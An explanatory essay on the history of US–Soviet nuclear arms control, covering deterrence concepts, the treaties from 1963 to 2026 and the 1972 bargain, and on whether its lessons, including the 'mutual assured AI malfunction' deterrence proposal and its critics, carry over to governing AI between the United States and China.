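# What nuclear arms control teaches about governing AI: limits between two powers and competition among many

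## Nuclear deterrence and the treaties it produced

In nuclear arms control, rivals agree to limit the number, type, testing or use of their nuclear weapons without giving them up. Most of it consists of treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The first treaties to limit their arsenals date from 1972, and the last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Scholars and former officials now study this record for guidance on governing artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty limits what AI the two leading powers, the United States and China, may build. How useful the record is depends on why the treaties worked, and in particular on whether they needed exactly two rivals of about equal strength.

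Nothing in the first years of nuclear weapons pointed towards arms control treaties. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and was then the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan to place all atomic weapons under an international authority, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both countries then built hydrogen bombs, and missiles that could reach the other's cities in half an hour. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison put the two arsenals at a combined peak of more than 60,000 weapons.

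### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harm far greater than its possible gains. The United States deterred a Soviet strike on New York by standing ready to destroy Moscow. Deterrence requires both the means and the will to carry out the threat, and an adversary that doubts either may attack anyway.

Even a large arsenal may not secure the means to retaliate, because an attacker can target the weapons themselves. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second-strike force is made up of the weapons that would survive it and could be used to retaliate. A submarine hidden in the Atlantic can still fire after the enemy has destroyed every silo and airfield at home. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought survival was perhaps the most important property a deterrent force could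 have. American planners spread their weapons over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles (the "triad") so that an enemy who found a weakness in one would still face the others.

Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, for example by aiming an American warhead at a Soviet missile silo instead of at Leningrad. The early arms control theorists worried more about counterforce than about attacks on cities, though it sounds more humane, because it can reward striking first. If each side has 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead on each, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains nothing by going first. If each missile instead carries ten warheads with separate targets, ten missiles could, in principle, destroy a hundred, and whoever fires first wins the exchange.

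In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the pressure to attack in a crisis depends on how much better it is to strike first than second, and on how likely war looks. If the advantage is large and war seems close, even a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Its preparations alarm the other side, which starts to reason the same way. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure. By this logic, a submarine is stabilising because the enemy can hardly find it, while a large, accurate land-based missile is destabilising because it is both a threat to the other side's silos and a target for its missiles. Missile defence is also destabilising, because a shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that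 a number of scholars doubt that anyone can sort weapons this way, or that governments choose their weapons with such distinctions in mind.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side keeps a second-strike force able to destroy the other's society. American vulnerability was evident by 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, when US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. The condition is also called mutual vulnerability, because neither government can protect its population. In 1985 President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

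Parity is rough equality in the size of nuclear forces. New START, for example, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. MAD can exist without parity, because a smaller arsenal can deter a larger one if enough of it survives an attack. In 1962 the United States still had the superior force, but the estimate of 62 million deaths applied despite that advantage.

Mutual vulnerability protects a state's own territory better than it protects that state's allies. A promise to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf is called extended deterrence. West Berlin was the hardest case because it was a Western enclave deep inside East Germany, surrounded by far stronger Warsaw Pact armies. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) describes a memorandum by Schelling that President Kennedy read in July 1961. Schelling reasoned that Moscow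 would not believe a threat of all-out war over Berlin, so any nuclear use should be meant primarily to signal rising risk, and the target's military value should be secondary. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that three detonations would invite six, and six would invite twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantage of a full first strike. Gavin complains that Schelling was also the leading theorist of stability, and that American policy drew on both sides of his work. Jervis is less troubled. He argues that because nobody can be sure where a limited war will stop, even a limited response carries some risk of catastrophe, and that risk can deter an attack on an ally without making either side's arsenal vulnerable.

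A contest is bipolar when two powers can seriously threaten each other, tripolar when three can, and multipolar when several can. Europe in 1914, with about six great powers, was multipolar. The Cold War was bipolar even though Britain, France and China all had the bomb by 1964, because their arsenals were far smaller than those of the superpowers. Even now the United States and Russia hold some 86 percent of the world's warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Jervis notes that scholars have long disputed whether bipolar or multipolar systems are more prone to war. Arms control theorists set the question aside because no policy could change the number of powers, and they wrote about crisis stability as a problem between two interchangeable actors.

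### What arms control is for

Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, proposed studying military collaboration with potential enemies as a field in its own right. The aim of such collaboration was to make war less likely or to reduce its scope and violence. At the time, supporters of disarmament and war planners regarded each other as opponents, and saying that the United States shared military interests with the Soviet Union could sound soft on communism. Hostile states do share such interests, because both can lose a war even if only one can win it. Jervis calls this shared interest the fundamental postulate of arms control.

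Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin turned this into a programme in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to a summary by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the book gives arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence of a war if one comes. These aims can conflict. For example, a treaty that replaces vulnerable missiles with submarines may make war less likely but cost both sides a great deal of money.

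*The Purposes of Arms Control* identifies two purposes besides stability, the one Schelling and Halperin had most in mind. Some advocates want disarmament because they think arms industries and military establishments promote war, and they accept a modest treaty as a step towards abolition. Others think certain states cause wars and want an advantage over them, so they seek terms that restrict a dangerous rival more than themselves, as the United States and Britain did between the world wars when they limited Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength. According to the paper, the successful treaties served several of these purposes at once, so a signature alone does not show that both parties had accepted the theory of mutual vulnerability.

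### The agreements, 1963 to 2026

The treaties count different things. A warhead is the explosive device, a delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it, and a launcher is the silo or submarine tube that fires a missile. "Strategic" weapons have the range to strike the other superpower's homeland. The table follows the timeline in Masters and Baumgartner's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*. The START I limits come from Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026), the interceptor limits from the Arms Control Association, and the end dates of START I and the 2002 treaty from Collina.

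| Signed | Agreement | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty (with Britain) | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | No expiry date |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences: 200 interceptors each, later 100 | US withdrawal, June 2002 |
| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Five-year term ran out in 1977 |
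| 1979 | SALT II | Missile launchers and strategic bombers | Never took effect; President Carter asked the Senate to shelve it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles each | Expired 5 December 2009 |
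| 1993 | START II | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each; no land-based missiles with several warheads | Never took effect; Russia abandoned it in 2002 |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | Deployed strategic warheads | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Expired 5 February 2026 |

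The treaties of the 1970s limited launchers, which left each side free to add warheads to the missiles it already had. The INF Treaty was the first to reduce the arsenals, by abolishing a whole class of missile. START I then made deep cuts in long-range forces. Each side had more than 10,000 deployed warheads in 1990, and Good Authority credits the treaty with removing roughly 80 percent of the strategic weapons then in existence. New START made further cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) explains its logic: each country could already hold the other at risk and could meet its security aims under the caps.

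Two other kinds of agreement are not in the table. Confidence-building measures reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability. Examples are the 1963 hotline between the two governments and a 1971 agreement on procedures for nuclear accidents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) has 190 parties and mainly restrains states without nuclear weapons. In November 2026, as the American, Russian and Chinese presidents prepared to meet in Shenzhen, no treaty had replaced New START.

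### The claim about two rivals

The strongest form of the objection to applying this record elsewhere starts from the unusual position of the two superpowers. Each could destroy the other whatever the other built. An extra thousand warheads added little safety, so each gave up little by accepting a ceiling, and a modest violation could not change the outcome of a war. Each had only one opposing arsenal to count, first with satellites and later also with inspectors on the ground, and could compare the total with its own. Each could also respond directly to cheating. If Moscow broke a limit, Washington knew whom to blame and could build more weapons in response, which penalized only the violator. Because each government could expect the other to match its restraint or its violations, both had a reason to comply that did not depend on goodwill.

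On this argument, a third power of similar strength damages every part of this. If all three have equal forces, any two that combine outnumber the third two to one. A state that builds more weapons in response to one rival's cheating also threatens the rival that kept its word. Punishing a violator costs money and risks a crisis, and with three or more parties, each can hope that another will do it. Two powers have one relationship to maintain, five have ten, and ten have forty-five, and a breakdown in any of them can give the other powers a reason to rearm. On this view, several rivals cannot reproduce the bargain however well they draft it, because it depended on the situation of the two parties.

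The objection combines a claim about why the American and Soviet limits held with a claim about what several rivals can do. The first claim could be true and the second false if larger groups can sustain limits by other means.

Writers apply the nuclear record to AI for different purposes. Kissinger and Allison used it to argue for negotiation. They described Washington and Moscow as "duopolists" with a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, and urged President Biden and President Xi to open talks on AI arms control while that remained so. Academic work uses the record more broadly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by problem: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international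 institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Some adapt a concept, as in "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposed condition in which each state deters a rival's bid for AI dominance by being able to sabotage it. Others adapt an institution, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency, or treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium. Hatz finds that much of this work does not depend on the two technologies being closely alike, because researchers use the nuclear case as a source of vocabulary, a warning about what failed, or a precedent for bold proposals. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that critics see the comparison as a distraction from what is new about AI, though McNamara himself recommends borrowing the Cold War practice of reciprocal risk reduction. Kissinger and Allison also conceded large differences: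 private companies lead the development of AI, it advances too fast for decades of negotiation, and it does not come in physical units that a rival can count.

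## How mutual vulnerability made limits acceptable

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to agree on controls for nuclear weapons in 1946. They failed, and did not limit their strategic forces until 1972. They were the two governments whose agreement mattered most in 1946, so having two main parties was not enough to produce a deal. By 1972, each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles.

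### The Baruch Plan

The plan that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations began as a report for the State Department. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed that inspections alone could not stop a state from building a bomb. They wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the raw material for bombs and run every activity with a military use. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. This guarded against breakout, in which a state moves from compliance to a decisive advantage before others can respond.

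Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Baruch hardened this scheme before presenting it in June 1946. He returned mining and refining to private companies, promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, with no matching American disclosure, and the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Five days later Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, though only the United States had any. They would keep the veto and punish violators under their own laws. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice amounted to a veto.

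Because only the United States had the bomb, any order of steps would have favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, remarked that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. After the survey, Washington could abandon the plan with its arsenal intact and a better knowledge of Soviet targets. Starting with American disarmament would have left the United States exposed to a secret Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow to threaten its existence.

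Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to take such risks. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, believed it gave them diplomatic leverage, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. He does not appear to have feared the American weapons much. The United States had only 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet Union had none until 1949. Neither side was yet certain to be destroyed if the other attacked.

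Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined. They list several changes that might have produced an agreement, including a Soviet Union content with junior status, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, leaders with much more foresight about the arms race, and parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find. A single case cannot show which of these mattered most. The plan also went far beyond any later treaty, since it would have ended national control of atomic weapons, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a modest limit could have worked in 1946.

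Oppenheimer himself soon turned to modest limits. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes a State Department advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired in the early 1950s. Its members thought that the Soviet bomb had made reliable international control impossible and that unrestrained competition would be suicidal. They recommended that the two governments negotiate limits on the number and type of weapons, so that neither need fear a "sudden knock-out blow". The limits would require no more inspection than Moscow could tolerate. The 1972 agreements were much like this proposal, but at the time neither country's politics allowed such limits.

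### How many warheads are enough

Mutual vulnerability gave the superpowers a shared interest in avoiding all-out war. It also lowered the value of additional weapons. In 1964 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 weapons had to survive a Soviet first strike for the United States to be sure of destroying a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich compares this figure with the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START later allowed.

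Suppose that a state has *N* warheads, that a first strike destroys a fraction *k* of them, and that the attacker's defences then stop a fraction *d* of those that remain. The number that reach their targets is

*N* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*).

If 400 arriving warheads are enough to deter, an attacker with no defences must destroy more than about 74 percent of a 1,550-warhead force to escape devastating retaliation. Adding 1,000 warheads to that force raises the threshold only to about 84 percent. The extra warheads therefore make a difference only if the attacker can destroy between about 74 and 84 percent of the force.

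Defences increase the number of warheads a state needs. If a first strike destroys 70 percent of its 1,550 warheads, 465 survive, which is still enough to deliver 400. If defences stop half of those, only about 232 arrive. To deliver 400, the state would then need about 2,667 warheads, over 1,100 more than it has.

| Share of the force that a first strike destroys | Warheads needed without defences | Warheads needed if defences stop half |
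|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 800 | 1,600 |
| 70 percent | 1,333 | 2,667 |
| 90 percent | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A state that sees its rival building a missile shield therefore has a reason to build more missiles, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) points out, and the rival then needs a larger shield. A ceiling on missiles is hard to accept while defences are unrestricted, because a force that is adequate when the treaty is signed may not be adequate ten years later. Unrestricted missiles also make it harder to limit defences. If the rival is free to add accurate missiles, *k* rises, and a state that fears for its silos will want interceptors to protect them. Negotiators therefore had good reason to treat offence and defence together.

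All of this assumes that 400 warheads are enough to deter. McNamara's figure was a judgement about how much destruction Soviet leaders would find unacceptable, and a tenth of that might have been enough to deter them. Krepinevich worries instead that a few hundred warheads might be too few. A government with that many left after an attack could destroy the attacker's cities, but it might hold its fire because the attacker would destroy its own cities in return. The attacker, with most of its arsenal unused, could then blackmail it. People who take this possibility seriously care how many weapons each side would have left after a first exchange, so they reject the claim that more warheads add little. Many Americans who opposed arms control in the 1970s reasoned this way, though no nuclear war has tested either their view or McNamara's.

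### The agreements of 1972

At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara argued to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences could set off an arms race and might even provoke a first strike on the country that built them. Kosygin rejected the reasoning, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The Soviet government later changed its position, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

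The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned any nationwide missile defence. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. Neither side could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, or interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. The treaty also limited large radars, because a country with a full network of them would already have the foundation for a nationwide system. The United States had to stop work on a site in Montana but could finish another in North Dakota, and the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each.

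These terms limited the force needed for retaliation. If each of the 200 interceptors stopped a warhead, a retaliating state would need 600 surviving warheads to deliver 400. If it lost 70 percent of its warheads before retaliating, it would have to start with 2,000, compared with 2,667 if defences could stop half of those launched. The state could also aim at cities outside the two defended areas. Interceptors around silos even help preserve mutual vulnerability because they protect weapons meant for retaliation. According to an official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the purpose was that each country "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles.

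The second agreement, the SALT I interim agreement, froze missile launchers for five years. Neither side could start new silos for long-range land-based missiles. Each could add missile tubes on submarines up to a ceiling, but only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. Each would check the other's compliance from outside its territory, chiefly by satellite. The Department of State (1972) set out the numbers for Nixon two weeks after the signing.

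| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos and other fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes before any replacement of older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Because each additional tube replaced another launcher, the totals stayed at 1,710 missile launchers for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union, almost 40 percent more. The United States could accept this gap because it led in long-range bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

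SALT I could take effect only together with the ABM Treaty. Before signing, the American delegation formally stated that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could endanger supreme American interests and justify withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. No such agreement came within five years. SALT II was signed only in 1979 and never took effect, yet the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002. Governments evidently treated the link between offence and defence as looser than the reasoning behind the 1972 agreements implied.

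### Several warheads on one missile

The freeze on launchers did not cover multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile carry several separately aimed warheads. According to Russian Life (2007), the United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967 but was converting those it had. The Department of State assured Nixon that the interim agreement did not prevent the United States from replacing older missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, or the submarine-launched Poseidon, which could carry ten or more. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles could carry more of them.

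MIRVs undid part of what the ABM Treaty had achieved by giving an attacker an advantage, which the formula represents as a higher *k* for weapons in silos. If the share lost in a first strike rises from 50 to 90 percent, the force needed without defences rises from 800 to 4,000. Krepinevich notes that a single missile might also destroy a naval base with several submarines in port, or dozens of bombers on an airfield. Both governments kept some of their forces ready to launch on warning of an attack, and false alarms several times brought them uncomfortably close to launching.

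The danger was smaller for submarines at sea, because MIRVs made them more powerful without making them easier to find. Each of the 41 American boats had 16 missile tubes. With ten warheads on every missile, one boat carried 160, so three surviving boats could deliver more than McNamara's 400. This is a good reason to doubt that either superpower came close to losing its ability to retaliate in the 1970s. Critics in Washington still regularly cited the Soviet missiles that threatened American silos as an argument against SALT. Gallagher recounts that one group of critics, the Committee on the Present Danger, claimed Moscow was using arms control to lull the West while it gained superiority.

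Negotiators returned to MIRVs in SALT II, which limited each side to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. That limit was still high. With only three warheads each, those missiles would carry 3,960, nearly four for every American silo. The treaty was not ratified, but each government said it would respect the limits as long as the other did. The United States abandoned that commitment in 1986.

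### Other explanations of the bargain

If the negotiators of 1972 were trying to preserve mutual vulnerability, we would expect tight limits on defences and on weapons suited to a first strike. They agreed to the limits on defences but left most of the first-strike weapons alone, and the record of how Washington reached its position suggests that other motives were at work. The historian John Maurer traces that record in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed missile defence because they thought it would upset the strategic balance. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted it because American electronics and computing promised a system far better than anything the Soviets could build. In 1969 they proposed Safeguard, a network of a dozen sites. The Senate approved funding for its first phase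 that August only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

The vote led Laird and Packard to favour a treaty. If Congress would pay for only two sites, they wanted the Soviets held to the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites at most, and Moscow immediately accepted in principle. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, the Pentagon asked for a four-to-one advantage, then two-to-one, and finally for thousands of interceptors around American silos while the Soviets kept only those around Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal limits. The Pentagon secured permission for testing and for research into new technologies, and the National Security Council staff joined it in insisting on a withdrawal clause. Both saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet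 defences until American technology and politics were ready.

Maurer's evidence rules out the idea that Washington signed because it had embraced mutual vulnerability. Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement should preserve equality at worst and an American edge at best. The evidence is more consistent with the claim that vulnerability shaped the terms. Laird and Packard tried for an advantage and failed, in part because Moscow would not grant one. The Soviet Union could refuse because it was able to counter American interceptors with more missiles. In 1946, by contrast, each side's proposals would have left the other worse off, and neither had a symmetric alternative to offer.

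Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), go further in arguing against MAD. Green argues that American leaders in the 1970s never thought the nuclear balance was settled. They used arms control to shift the competition from numbers of missiles, where Congress would not let them keep up, to accuracy and other technologies in which the United States led. Lieber and Press argue that a secure second-strike force is harder to build and easier to lose than the theory of MAD supposes, which would explain why nuclear states keep competing. The United States kept improving its missiles' accuracy and its ability to track Soviet submarines long after 1972.

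These critics are persuasive about SALT I. The freeze stopped the construction of new silos, which the United States was not building anyway, and let it keep fitting MIRVs to its missiles. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written from the American side, presents this as an advantage. It says that the United States had no active submarine missile programme when the talks began, apart from fitting MIRVs to Poseidon, while Soviet yards were producing eight or nine boats a year and could have brought the Soviet fleet to 80 to 85 within five years. The agreement capped that fleet at 62. A negotiator could defend such a deal without believing in mutual vulnerability. The critics' case is weaker for the ABM Treaty. A government may dislike being vulnerable, spend heavily on escaping it, and still sign a treaty because it assumes it will not escape soon. Jervis and other defenders of MAD treat it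 mainly as a fact about what the weapons can do, whatever doctrine a government adopts.

Cost and domestic politics explain much of the timing. President Johnson, who first sought the treaty, was paying for the Vietnam War and a large social programme. He feared both the cost of a race to build missile defences and conservative attacks if he held back alone. An agreement with the Soviets would have spared him both. But the strategic situation affected what was worth paying for. A lasting shield might have justified great expense, but one the Soviets could overwhelm by adding warheads was much harder to justify. Partly for this reason, many experts and much of the public had turned against missile defence by the late 1960s. The Senate's reluctance to support it is therefore not an explanation fully separate from mutual vulnerability.

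Historians know less about Soviet thinking because they have far fewer documents from that side. Kosygin's reply at Glassboro suggests that the Soviet leadership did not at first share McNamara's theory, but by 1970 it wanted limits on defences. It may have come to accept the theory, or it may have feared that American technology would win a race, as Laird and Packard themselves expected. Maurer considers the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, with some signs that Moscow kept seeking a margin of superiority.

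### The third power in 1972

Relations with China also contributed to the deal between the two superpowers. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their shared border in 1969. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing, and Nixon went there in February 1972, three months before he signed the agreements in Moscow. Fear of an American partnership with China gave the Soviet government a new reason to improve its own relations with Washington. On this reading, a third power helped two rivals agree, which is evidence against the view that additional powers only make agreement harder.

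The opening to China came too late to supply the terms of the agreement, though it probably made the Soviet leaders keener to hold the summit and finish the work. Moscow had accepted low limits on missile defence in April 1970, over a year before Kissinger's trip to China, and in May 1971 the two governments publicly agreed to negotiate these limits along with some measures on offensive weapons. China was also too weak to upset the balance between the two powers. Safeguard had been intended partly as a limited defence against a Chinese attack, and by giving up a nationwide system the United States also accepted some future vulnerability to China, which was easier to do while the Chinese arsenal was tiny.

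Other third parties still caused friction. The statements attached to the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) record a Soviet claim that the submarines of America's NATO allies should count toward the American total. Moscow said it would accept up to 50 Western submarines with 800 missile tubes, including the 41 American submarines with 656, and reserved the right to build more if the allies exceeded their share. Washington rejected the claim twice, and the two governments signed without resolving it. They could leave the dispute open because nine allied submarines made little difference to the balance between forces of that size.

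### The withdrawal of 2002

By the late 1990s, many who valued the ABM Treaty only as a delaying measure thought the delay had served its purpose. Interceptors had improved, and smaller states such as North Korea were developing missiles that a thin defence might stop. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Workers began building a missile defence site in Alaska within days.

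Limits on offensive forces survived the end of the ban on defences, so they did not depend strictly on it. Russia did respond by abandoning START II, which banned the missiles best able to overwhelm a defence. But Bush and President Putin had signed a new treaty on offensive forces only weeks before, and New START followed in 2010. Limits probably remained acceptable because Russia could still retaliate. The United States went on to deploy a few dozen long-range interceptors. Even if each stopped one warhead, a Russian force of 1,550 that had lost 70 percent to a first strike could still deliver more than 400. Russia objected to what the defences might become, but it had less to lose from a ceiling than its protests implied.

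Mutual vulnerability explains the limits on defence much better than it explains the freeze on launchers, which owed more to what each side had already decided to build. It accounts for the equal limits on defences, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's survival through thirty years of disputes, and Russia's willingness to keep limiting its forces after the treaty ended. It does not explain the timing of the agreements. In 1962, American planners already expected catastrophic losses in a nuclear war, but strategic limits followed only a decade later, after the Soviet Union had approached parity and Congress had balked at the cost of defences. To accept limits, neither government had to think vulnerability was desirable, but each had to conclude that it could not escape vulnerability on terms it would accept and that its rival could not escape either.

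## Whether AI rivals are mutually vulnerable

AI does not by itself make rivals vulnerable to each other as nuclear weapons did. If American companies train a better model than Chinese companies do, Beijing cannot use the weaker Chinese model to punish Washington. Restraint is therefore safer than winning only if the danger comes from something other than the rival's AI. A rival that expects to lose might attack the leader's project before it succeeds, or the leader might succeed and then lose control of its system.

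Both arguments are about future systems. Superintelligence usually means AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding goal, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of the first danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They foresee a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

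They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including defences good enough to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival could not rely on promises that the leader would use this power peacefully, and it would also be in danger if the leader lost control of the system. They expect the rival to disable the project rather than wait, because its survival is at stake in both cases.

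Under MAIM, a state at first threatens its rival's AI project rather than its population. The escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. Starting low also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

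An intelligence recursion would justify an attack more clearly than any other activity. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses this term for AI systems carrying out AI research with no human researchers involved. Thousands of these systems might design their own successors at machine speed. The paper describes this as the most plausible way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Human oversight would also be weakest during this process.

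For the threat to work, each government must be able to see when a rival's project is approaching this point and distinguish it from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. It must also be able to attack the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think both conditions hold for now. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to preserve this vulnerability. States would avoid hardening their projects against attack, build data centres far from cities, discuss which kinds of research they would treat as a threat, and eventually accept inspections.

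If all this held, each government would expect others to stop any bid it made for dominance, so it would have little reason to make one. It would also expect to be able to stop a rival's bid, so it would have less reason to race out of fear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a regime as a possible default and notes that states could make it more stable by improving their ability to monitor and interfere with each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas in a race each tries to slow only the other. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the arrangement to last indefinitely, but they hope it would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

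Despite the similar name, MAIM is a threat to act first, while mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a threat to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAD, cities are exposed but enough weapons are safe, whereas under MAIM the AI project itself is exposed, like a missile in a silo. Such a target gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, and MAIM depends on that advantage. In MAIM's favour, destroying a nuclear power's data centres does not disarm it, because it still has its nuclear weapons. But that also means the victim can hit back, which an attacker has to take into account.

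### Objections to MAIM

A deterrent threat works best when both sides can recognise the act that triggers it. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent. A state could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. MIRI argues that even a well-chosen red line would be hard to apply, for several reasons. Companies hand over research to AI gradually. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended. Its abilities can also grow after training in ways its developers do not fully foresee, and a foreign government would know even less.

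Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on its own is a clear enough line, and that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The example supports their general point but applies poorly to AI, because a national blackout is sudden and obvious, while research is automated gradually inside companies. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power in data centres, where governments could see a violation more easily. That might make the threat workable, but states would also have to give up far more than a bid for dominance.

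Researchers also disagree about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support drawing lines earlier if it proved faster. Nobody has seen a recursion, so governments would have to choose a margin of safety without knowing how much time they had.

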